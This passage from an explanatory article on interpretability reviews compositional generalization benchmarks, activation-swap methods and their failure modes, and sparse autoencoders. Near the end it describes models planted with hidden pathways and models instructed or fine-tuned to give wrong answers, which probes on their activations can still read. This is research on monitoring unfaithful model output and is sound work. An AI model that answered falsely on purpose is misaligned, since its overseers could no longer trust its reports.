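| Noun: subject to object | 100 | 86% | 93% | 91% |
| Verb: active to passive | 1 | 99% | 45% | 48% |
| Verb: active to passive | 100 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| "The cake on the plate": object to subject | not applicable | 0% | 0% | 0% |

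In the last case, all the words were familiar, but the networks had only seen a phrase like "on the plate" attached to an object. They also failed almost completely on sentences that were more deeply embedded than any in training, usually because they ended the formula too early. Kim and Linzen call these cases structural generalization, as opposed to lexical generalization, which places a familiar word in a familiar structure.

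Some of the failures may have more to do with the formulas than with the sentences. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" contains hedgehog(x₁), where the number gives the word's place in the sentence, counting from zero. For "Emma appreciated the hedgehog", the network has to write \*hedgehog(x₃), with an asterisk because the noun follows "the". It has never seen this word with either that number or an asterisk. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that three incidental details of the format strongly affect performance and call the benchmark's validity into question. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models did much better on new structures with a revised format that kept the formulas' meanings.

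Success on new combinations can also be misleading. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that lexical generalization in COGS amounts to filling fixed templates. A network might learn a template for "someone liked something" and put "hedgehog" in the gap without being able to build a new structure.

### Old scores and new models

The scores above come from 2019 to 2023, and many are for networks that are tiny by current standards. Kim and Linzen's largest had 45 million parameters and trained only on their dataset. But a better score from a current language model would be hard to interpret, because such a model has probably read many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may be able to establish strong systematicity only in networks whose training they control. For this they recommend SLOG, a benchmark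 that adopts the changes from *ReCOGS* and adds 17 kinds of generalization.

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues still treat poor performance on new combinations as a well-established result, citing studies from 1998 to 2025. Goodale and Mascarenhas found the same year that a supposedly systematic model struggled slightly outside its training data, which is consistent with this. Neither is a measurement of the strongest current models.

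### Removing a subnetwork

A network might also be modular in its weights. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick tested for this with an "odd one out" task based on a 2022 benchmark for compositional visual reasoning by Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues. The network sees four images, three of which follow a rule, and must pick the one that doesn't. In one version, the rule is that one shape is inside another and touching it. The network could check the two conditions separately or learn a single template for "inside and touching".

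Lepori and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train a network on the full rule.
2. Freeze its weights and search for a small subset of them that can detect whether one shape is inside the other. Set all the other weights to zero.
3. Test this subnetwork on images that break only the "inside" condition, then on images that break only the "touching" condition. It should do better on the first set.
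4. Restore the full network and set only the subnetwork's weights to zero. What remains should do better on the second set.

If the network had learned a single template, removing the subnetwork should have harmed both abilities equally. The researchers repeated the test for the other condition, as neuroscientists do to establish a double dissociation.

They used three visual rules, each of which combined two of the properties "inside", "touching" and number of shapes. Two types of convolutional network, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, learned the rules almost perfectly in nearly every case. A vision transformer never reached 90% accuracy, so they left it out. They also trained a small version of BERT to pick the odd one out of four sentences by checking whether a verb agreed with its subject, or whether a word such as "themselves" agreed with the noun it referred to.

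The results generally showed the expected pattern, but not always strongly. In a ResNet50 that had learned the rule about number and touching, "touching" seemed to have a small subnetwork of its own, while the weights for number were more spread out. When the researchers repeated the search in networks with random weights, three of the patterns from the trained networks, including this one for number, did not differ significantly from the random ones, but the rest did. Pretraining BERT on ordinary text made its subnetworks more clearly separate, but similar pretraining had no obvious benefit for images.

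The search favored modular results. For each condition, the researchers tried 24 settings and kept the one that gave the largest difference between the two abilities after removal. They chose it on separate validation images, which makes a chance result less likely, but the published differences still describe the most modular division they found, not a typical one.

The experiment examines how the network computes, not what its representations are made of. A network could use separate weights to detect red and square, then pass on a single code for "red square" with no reusable parts. It could also use a single set of weights to produce a vector with separate subspaces for color and shape. Lande similarly distinguishes the structure of a mental representation from the way the mind assembles it. To find out whether the activations had separable parts, Lepori and colleagues would have had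 to edit them.

They also did not test whether the modular networks handled new combinations better, leaving that question to future work. An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that modularity helps. According to their summary of it, Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that a network had separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication, but that in tasks such as SCAN, a subnetwork that could handle one part of the data often failed on another.

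### Why might a compositional code fail?

McCoy and colleagues' own results make the hedgehog problem more puzzling. If networks represent sentences with systematic pairs of fillers and roles, a network that has learned the word "hedgehog" and the object role should be able to combine them.

They suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it has encountered. To show that this is possible, they use word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the text around it. Its vectors reportedly follow patterns such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. (Later researchers questioned how well this works, but the argument needs only the possibility.) For example, the vectors might be:

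| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) |
| woman | (1, 2) |
| king | (4, 0) |
| queen | (4, 2) |

Here king − man + woman is (4, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 2) = (4, 2), the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table with a separate entry for each word, and it isn't designed to calculate one entry from the others. The pattern emerges because training adjusts every entry. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its entry might keep an arbitrary starting value, such as (−3, 7).

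A researcher who knew the other three vectors could still work out that "queen" belongs at (4, 2), but the program couldn't because it would only look up the entry. Similarly, a network could pass McCoy and colleagues' test with withheld pairs and still fail on new combinations, because they withheld the pairs from their formula but not from the network's training.

### Is this what happens?

McCoy and colleagues present the thought experiment as an argument about what is possible in principle, and leave open for future work whether something similar happens in more complex networks. A transformer or recurrent network computes its representation of a sentence rather than looking it up, so it might extend the pattern where word2vec can't.

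Kim and Linzen's networks could use a word in a new role once they had seen it often enough in the old one. With more examples of the word in its old role, accuracy rose from between 5% and 31% to between 86% and 93%. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the networks store a separate entry for each pair of a word and a role. If they did, more examples of "hedgehog" as a subject would not supply the missing entry for "hedgehog" as an object.

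A modified version fits better. One example may be too few to give "hedgehog" a vector like those of other nouns, and later layers may then fail to process it as a noun. This still wouldn't explain why the networks always failed on "The cake on the table burned", since they had been trained on all its words. Because Kim and Linzen examined only the outputs, their results don't show whether the representation of "hedgehog" caused the failures.

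The fault could also lie in a later stage that hasn't learned to apply the available information to new tasks. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks that combined a set of hidden variables in different ways. The researchers could read the variables from the transformer's activations, but the transformer didn't use them on tasks unlike those in its training, and failed. It succeeded when the researchers added a second network that explicitly received the variables as input.

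Constituent surgery could help distinguish the two explanations. A researcher would train a network without ever showing it "hedgehog" as an object, fit McCoy and colleagues' formula to its representations of other sentences, and use the formula to calculate the representation of a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object. They would then replace the network's own representation of that sentence with the calculated one. A correct answer would mean that the later layers could handle the new combination and that the network had failed to form the right representation, as in the word2vec example. If the answer was still wrong, and the same procedure worked for familiar combinations, the later layers would be the more likely cause.

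## When does a successful or failed substitution mislead?

When a researcher swaps part of an activation and the network gives the predicted answer, the edit caused that answer. To conclude that the network has a constituent there, the researcher must also assume that the network uses that part the same way on ordinary inputs. This assumption can be false in several ways. A failed swap can also mislead, because a network may have the constituent and still give the wrong answer.

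### Maps that do the network's work

A method more flexible than DAS could bend and stretch an activation as well as rotate it, as long as it could undo the change exactly. This extra freedom can make a swap succeed in a network that has no separate parts.

The conjunctive code for colored shapes is an example. No linear subspace of that code works for every color swap. But a non-linear map could relabel its four vectors like this:

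| Object | Vector in the network | Vector after the map |
|---|---|---|
| red square | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| red circle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| blue square | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| blue circle | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1, 0, 0) |

To give the red square the blue circle's color, the researcher replaces the first number in (1, 1, 0, 0) with −1. The map turns the result, (−1, 1, 0, 0), back into (0, 0, 1, 0), the network's own vector for a blue square. Every other color swap works too, but the network has no part that stands for color. The map does the recombining, using a built-in list of which vector goes with which combination.

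Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the map can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
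- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, the map can identify the network's input from an activation. Under the third, it can select an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on the matching task that Geiger and colleagues had used for DAS. Accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

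They had even more success with Pythia language models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They looked for a variable that records the order of the names, and their maps found it with 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't complete the sentences correctly, so they don't meet the fifth condition.

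The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose during training roughly as the largest model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. A linear map can't keep a separate rule for each combination. If it changes red to blue by adding a vector to squares, it has to add the same vector to circles. This restriction lets DAS distinguish a separable code from a conjunctive one.

Restricting the search to linear maps also assumes that the network stores the feature in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks encoded information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss a real constituent encoded that way. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They are inclined to trust the linear maps because the maps' accuracy tracked the model's performance, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps aren't completely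 reliable either, since their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own.

A stricter test set helps with any kind of map. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed when the test sentences contained only names the maps had not been trained on. Testing on new sentences alone may therefore not reveal that a map has memorized the names.

### Waking a dormant pathway

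A linear swap can also succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number. For the input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and it computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries the number through the network.

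Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Now suppose the researcher instead swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base activations gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

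The swap has the predicted effect even though it leaves the third unit alone. The first unit supplies the information about the source, and the second turns it into a change in the output. On ordinary inputs, no information passes between these two units.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, using the same task about Mary and John. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer includes a small network, the MLP, which in GPT-2 produces 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation therefore don't affect later computation.

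They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the MLP of a middle layer and once in the residual stream. The table shows how far each swap shifted the model's preference for the right name, and how often its answer changed. A shift of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
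| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(The residual stream has no part that is disconnected from everything later, so for the last row they removed what three important attention heads ignore.)

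In the MLP, swapping one direction had a considerable effect, while swapping the whole activation had almost none. Most of the direction's effect depended on dimensions that can't influence the output by themselves. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching for directions in the stream itself, since information from earlier components can't bypass it.

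Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should discover. They also argue that the test for illusions would reject the right answer in the tiny network, which is the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1). This direction has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without this part, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

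That result comes from using a vector shorter than length one, but a swap along a direction requires a vector of length one. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. The same calculation gives 5 for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So removing the disconnected part can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the axes exchanges the two directions' roles.

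The evidence from GPT-2 doesn't depend on the example, but Wu and colleagues object to it on other grounds. The swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that a shift in preference can look large when the probabilities barely change. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, lowering this to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50%, though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three with an effect this large would reliably change the answer.

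Both points seem right, and together they suggest that researchers who report only the shift in preference are most at risk of being misled. They might have accepted the MLP direction unless they had also swapped the whole activation, while a researcher who required most answers to change would not have accepted it.

Makelov and colleagues found larger effects for facts. In a bigger version of GPT-2, swapping a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions came from a single pair of facts, so it may have encoded only "give the other answer". This is a fair criticism of treating the direction as a finding about the model, but it also confirms that a swap can change an answer completely without revealing where the model stores the fact.

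### Activations the network never produces

The swap in the tiny network produced (3, 2, 1), an activation that no input could cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. If a network's activations fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. The paper proves that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the region the activations fill, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

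The exception matters for tests of independent variation because activations fill such a box when each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. If two features vary independently and the inputs include all their combinations, swapping them should keep activations within the normal range. If swaps regularly push activations outside that range, this suggests that the features depend on each other, at least in the inputs the researcher used.

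The paper also measured activations after three common kinds of edit: Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and swaps with Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that were further from normal activations than normal activations were from one another. The conclusions of such experiments can still be right, because an unusual value is harmless if later layers don't use it, or if they respond only to its sign and the edit hasn't changed the sign.

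It can be harmful if it activates a unit that is normally silent. In an example from the paper, a network answers "A" if any of three units is active and "B" otherwise. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the average activations for A and for B:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
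| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the first does so through a unit that is never active for a real A. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. An edit can also seem harmless in one context and cause a different error in another. Nobody can check every context.

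One remedy in the paper adds a penalty to the search. The penalty pulls each edited activation toward the average of normal activations with the intended features. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the edited activations more normal without reducing accuracy. However, the penalty treats harmless and harmful differences from normal activations alike, and the paper acknowledges that a silent unit may still have become active even when the difference is smaller.

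Distance from normal activations may be a poor warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any prompt in their tests, but some edits activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which successful edits had depended on them.

One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". Distance from the normal activations was a poor guide to whether an edit had worked for the right reason. On two common measures of distance, successes through a planted pathway were further from normal than genuine successes in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, so they were, if anything, closer to normal.

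Examining the later layers was more useful. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has when the model normally gives the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. When a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the test identified wrong-mechanism successes in 82% to 100% of comparisons. It was much less reliable when every neuron had an ordinary value and only the combination was unusual.

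When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the same task with the more visible kinds of planted pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. But in ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons taking values outside their usual range.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes in a grammar task showed this dependence. These successes came from a version of DAS that could not use the directions with the most variation or the direction it would normally have found. The result mainly shows a risk of excluding those directions from the search. It doesn't show that 30% of ordinary swaps are misleading, though the method could also have missed pathways in which every neuron looks normal.

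### When a real part fails the test

Sometimes a swap fails because the researcher has replaced too little. Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 again for the order of the names. Swapping a single direction in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, and most of this information entered the stream through the attention heads of one layer. But searching each of those heads separately failed every time, and searching the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time. Someone who tested one head at a time would have concluded that none of them represented the order.

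Each head may have shifted the model's preference, but not enough to change the answer. If so, the measure that exaggerated the MLP's importance might have revealed the heads' contributions. Measuring both the shift in preference and the number of changed answers makes it easier to notice when a component's importance has been exaggerated or its contribution missed.

A network can also spread information over several tokens, as GPT-OSS seems to do with sentence structure. One can test for this by editing all the likely places together while keeping other features the same. If the joint edit works and the separate edits don't, the part exists but isn't in one place.

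Later layers may also undo the change. A 2023 study by McGrath and others, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some components of language models become active only when a researcher disables another component. GPT-2 has such backups for the attention heads that copy the right name. Here a dormant pathway causes a false negative, not a false positive as in the examples above. A researcher can detect this by checking the activations in the layers just after the edit. If the feature changes there and later returns to its old value, the swap worked but later layers reversed it.

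Finally, constituents may limit one another, as the neighboring segments of an outline do on Lande's account of vision. If a network represented outlines this way, replacing one segment with another that pointed in a completely different direction should fail, even though each segment had its own representation.

You can't distinguish a rule that limits combinations from a conjunctive code with a single failed swap, but the pattern of failures helps. If a rule limits the combinations, swaps should work whenever the new segment fits its neighbors, and replacing two neighboring segments together might work where replacing one doesn't. In a conjunctive code, there would be no reason for success to depend on whether the segments were aligned.

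### Can a sum have parts?

These problems all concern whether an experiment has found the right part, but there is also a philosophical objection that vectors added together have no parts to find. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin hold that a constituent must be present whenever the whole is, as "cats" is whenever someone writes "cats chase dogs", and that sums of vectors don't meet this requirement. In the code for pairs of letters described earlier, "CA" is (7, 4), the sum of (6, 3) for C in first position and (1, 1) for A in second. Neither of those vectors appears in (7, 4), and many other pairs add up to it too, so the numbers alone don't determine what the parts are.

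Smolensky's tensor products offer a reply. McCoy and colleagues describe a procedure called unbinding, which recovers the filler of each role from the sum. It is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. For the pairs of letters, two simple formulas are enough:

first letter = first number − second number  
second letter = 2 × second number − first number

For (7, 4), the first letter is 7 − 4 = 3, which is C, and the second is 2 × 4 − 7 = 1, which is A. Other vectors may add up to (7, 4), but no other pair of letters in this code does. A later layer could compute each letter in one step, because layers multiply numbers by weights and add the results. The network would not need to produce (6, 3) to respond to C in first position.

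Recovering a part by unbinding doesn't meet Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement that the part be present, because a part can be recovered without being present. The number 21 determines its prime factors, 3 and 7, but neither digit appears in "21". Unbinding also shows only that a network could use the parts separately. The network might contain all the information needed to recover a letter but never respond to that letter by itself.

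Constituent surgery adds evidence about what the later layers use. After a successful edit, these layers respond as if only one element had changed, so they must be sensitive to a feature of the activation that varies with that element. In the letter code, the difference between the two numbers is such a feature. It is present in every activation, edited or not, and makes the same contribution whatever the second letter is.

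Successful surgery doesn't make the replaced component a constituent on the strict definition, because surgery can't put separate symbols into a sum that has none. But Lande observes that theorists understand "constituent part" in different ways. On a broader definition, a part is something that can vary separately, has content of its own and contributes that content to the whole. Successful surgery is good evidence for such parts if the researcher has also ruled out indivisible filler-role pairs and the errors described above.

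The broader definition suits most questions about networks because it concerns what the network can do with its representations. But the strict one distinguishes written sentences from network representations. Writing "cats chase dogs" requires writing "cats", whereas a network could learn an unrelated vector for any particular pair. If the network's code is systematic, that results from its training and needs an explanation.

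### Three readings of imperfect success

About nine in ten of McCoy and colleagues' edits in GPT-OSS had the intended effect. A result like this has at least three interpretations, which lead to different expectations about the remaining failures.

Eliminativism is the view that the network has no symbols. On this view, the formula is a convenient summary of vectors that work in some other way, much as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve. If so, the formula should become less accurate as sentences become less like those used to fit it.

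According to implementationalism, the network runs a symbol system, just as a computer's circuits run a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted this possibility in 1988. If this is right, failed substitutions would come from noise or from the researcher's choice of roles, and choosing better roles should remove many of them. The edits should also work about equally well for all words of the same type, because a rule about subjects applies to every subject.

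If limitivism is right, as McCoy and colleagues think, the symbolic description is nearly correct, but some failed substitutions reflect real features of the network. For example, moving an adjective might work less well for an unusual combination of words, because the words' vectors affect each other slightly. Explaining those cases would require the vectors as well as the symbols.

The current evidence fits eliminativism least well. If the formula were only a summary, it would be surprising that researchers could use it to move a clause from one noun to another and get the right sentence, or to predict filler-role pairs they had left out when fitting it. But those experiments used sentences from templates and small grammars, and a summary may work on that narrow range of sentences without working more generally.

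It is harder to choose between the other two explanations, implementation with noise and approximation. The decoders' greater accuracy with the formula's vectors for complex sentences is consistent with both, because a model that implemented the code exactly, but with some unrelated information added to its vectors, could give the same result. A more direct test would be to sort the failed edits by the words they contained. Failures unrelated to the words would favor implementation with noise, while failures that recurred with particular combinations of words, even with better roles, would favor approximation.

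## What would these tests change about interpretability?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation into a list of active features. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a perfect list might contain Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist. But it would contain the same four features if Greg were the physicist and Laura the nurse. If a network stores fillers bound to roles, someone who reads only the list can learn which people and jobs the text mentions, but not who has which job.

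Researchers could look for features that stand for whole combinations, such as "Greg is a nurse", or they could keep the names and jobs as separate features and look for whatever links them. These descriptions may fit the same activations about equally well. Substitution tests can help researchers choose between them by showing which parts the network treats separately.

### How combined features can mislead

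Wattenberg and Viégas describe three ways a network might combine features: with matrices, tensor products, or references from one token to another. They predict that each would cause problems for people who use feature dictionaries.

If a network uses matrices to mark roles, a dictionary will contain an "echo" of each concept for every role. These echoes may affect the network differently, so the best direction for predicting a behavior may not be the best one for controlling it. For example, suppose one number in an activation represents whether the current word is toxic, and another represents whether the previous word was. A researcher trains a probe only on activations at the last word of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". The first number is then always zero, so the probe relies on the second. Setting the second number to zero at every word while the network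 generates text may do little to prevent toxic output, because the first number may matter more.

Tensor products multiply every feature in one role by every feature in the other, so 1,000 features can form a million combinations. An SAE might list the common combinations as separate features and miss the rare ones. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which may be too rare to get its own feature even if "inspiring" and "architecture" each have one. They call such hidden information "dark matter". They also see possible signs of combined features in a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. Its dictionary had separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

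Binding IDs are one kind of reference between tokens, and they work as long as the tags of two items match. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the tags could be effectively random in each text, in which case a dictionary would find no consistent direction for them. The evidence so far is more encouraging. Feng and Steinhardt estimated tags by averaging over 500 texts, which would have canceled out random tags, but the averages worked when they exchanged them.

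Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and most of them concern idealized networks. They recommend building such codes artificially and checking what dictionary methods find in them.

### Deriving four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that filler-role structure explains why several existing methods work. They assume that a network's activations are roughly tensor product representations, then derive what each method should find. The letter-pair code described earlier can illustrate the first two derivations. It represents "CA" as (7, 4), the sum of (6, 3) for C in first position and (1, 1) for A in second.

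- **Analogies.** The formula predicts that lists and sentences will follow the same kind of pattern as king − man + woman ≈ queen. In the letter code, CA − CB + AB is (7, 4) − (8, 5) + (4, 3) = (3, 2), the code for "AA". First-position C and second-position B cancel out, leaving A in both positions.
- **Linear probes.** Unbinding the first letter means subtracting the second number from the first. A linear probe with the weights 1 and −1 does the same calculation, so it also recovers the filler of one role.
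- **Sparse autoencoders.** A probe for a sentence's subject recovers the subject's vector and compares it with the vector for every noun. An SAE feature for "actor as subject" makes just one of these comparisons.
- **Activation patching.** If two sentences differ only in their subjects, their activations should differ by one filler-role pair. A researcher can then calculate the replacement activation without running the model on the second sentence, as in constituent surgery.

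To test these derivations, Zhang and McCoy used recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. They also used three language models and three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. All the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For each network they fitted the formula to the activations, then used it to build each tool instead of training the tool in the usual way. These are some of the results:

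| Tool | Model | Trained | Built from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the subject | Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Probe for the subject | ModernBERT | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| SAE feature quality | GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| SAE feature quality | ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.8% |

(Feature quality is the probability that a feature is more active for a sentence containing its concept than for one without it. The trained SAEs in the table had no labels, whereas the formula had been fitted to labeled sentences.)

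Analogies built from the formula were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. Patching in calculated activations had almost the same effects as patching in real ones. The correlation between the two sets of effects was above 0.999 in all three language models, and the average difference was tiny.

The formula's probes also failed in some of the cases where trained probes did. One recurrent network reversed every test list correctly, but a trained probe identified the first number in the list only 59% of the time, and the formula's probe did so 57% of the time. When the formula's vectors replaced the network's own, the network still reversed 99.96% of the lists correctly, so a linear probe's low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

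These results are good evidence that the activations are sums of filler-role pairs, but weaker evidence that the pairs have parts. All four derivations, like constituent surgery, would also work if every pair had its own arbitrary vector. The fitted formula doesn't rule this out either, because it used at least 128 numbers to represent each of only 82 words, which is enough to fit any set of vectors for the pairs.

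The score for SAE features has a similar weakness. Suppose a feature responds to "actor" in any role, and we score it as a detector of "actor" as subject. It would be wrong only when "actor" is the object, which happens in one of every 77 sentences where "actor" isn't the subject. Its score would be about 99.4%, so a high score can't show that a feature records who did what.

Zhang and McCoy addressed the question of parts directly in an exploratory experiment by fitting the formula without certain pairs. When the formula supplied the networks' activations for lists with at least one omitted pair, the networks gave the right output 94% of the time on average. But if the lists were otherwise random, about 88% of them had only one omitted pair, and McCoy and colleagues showed that a formula can fill a single gap by elimination.

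The results for sentences are more persuasive. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors when the fit had included every noun-role pair in the sentence, and 95% when it had left one out. A formula with no information about that pair should have done much worse. But Zhang and McCoy didn't run this test on the language models or check how the reconstructed vectors affected behavior.

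### Which units are basic?

If the formula is right, the feature "actor as subject" combines a filler it shares with "actor as object" and a role it shares with "chef as subject". Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a reliable way of "factoring" features like these would help researchers identify the primitive features and organize their dictionaries.

Any vector is the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so dividing a feature into others isn't enough to show that it has parts. A pattern that holds across many features would be a better sign, and Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single linear transformation that turns each feature in a large set into its echo. The set has to be large because a linear transformation in a space of *n* dimensions can map any *n* linearly independent vectors to any *n* others. With 4,096 dimensions, a perfect match for 500 pairs of features would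 prove nothing by itself. A researcher would have to test the transformation on pairs not used to fit it, or restrict it to far fewer dimensions.

A substitution test could then check whether the network uses the parts separately:

1. Fit a transformation from subject features to object features, leaving out "chef".
2. Apply it to "chef as subject" to calculate a vector for "chef as object".
3. Take the model's activations for "the actor will see the pilot", subtract the vector for "pilot as object" and add the calculated one.
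4. Ask the model who will see whom, or have it turn the sentence into the passive.

If the model answers as though the actor will see the chef, the calculated vector can stand in for "chef as object". If this holds for many nouns, it would suggest that "chef as object" isn't a basic unit, because one can build it from a filler and a role that also occur elsewhere. If the calculated vector fails but the dictionary's vector for "chef as object" works, the pair is probably a unit of its own.

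A similar test could examine the features for prepositions. If "preposition in a scientific text" consists of a word class and a topic, replacing the scientific topic with poetry should make the model treat the text as poetry without changing how it handles the preposition.

A feature that has parts may still be a useful unit, just as "the red umbrella" is a constituent of a sentence although it contains three words. Which units are basic may also vary between layers. A city's country was easier to separate in some layers of Llama2-7B than in others, so dictionaries for different layers may need different units.

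### Reading statements from activations

Once researchers know how a model links its concepts, they can try to read whole statements from its activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an earlier method that starts with candidate statements. In one task, a text describes beakers of colored liquid and what happens to them. The researcher describes the possible states of a beaker, encodes these descriptions with a language model, and trains a classifier to choose the description that best fits the activations for that beaker. This works only if someone can list the possible states in advance.

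Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead build the statements from their parts. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favorite food. There are 60 possible names and 71 possible countries, jobs and foods, which can form 4,260 statements. The method needs to recognize only the 131 separate items:

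1. Linear probes check each token for a name, a country, a job or a food.
2. For each country, job or food, the method compares its tag with the tag of each name.
3. It outputs a statement linking the item to the name with the most similar tag.

The second step requires a subspace that contains the tags. To find one, the researchers erased the difference between the tags by moving them to their midpoint. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, that together helped the model give the right answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough. Swapping these dimensions between two names made the model exchange the people's countries, even in texts with three people, although the search had used only texts with two. Swapping a random subspace of any size did not have this effect.

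DAS also found subspaces that allowed the first two names to be swapped, but these were almost useless for reading statements. On the simplest texts, statements built with a 50-dimensional DAS subspace had an overlap of 0.35 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.36 for guessing which person each item belonged to. This comparison somewhat favors the researchers' own method, which also weighted the dimensions by importance. Still, the result shows that a subspace can pass a swap test and contain too much unrelated information to identify pairings.

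Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the probes with asking the model direct questions. They also tested two situations in which the model's answers were wrong. In one, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In the other, they had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table shows how often each method recovered exactly the right six statements, followed by the average overlap:

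| Text | Questions: all six right | Probes: all six right | Questions: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, "opposite" | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
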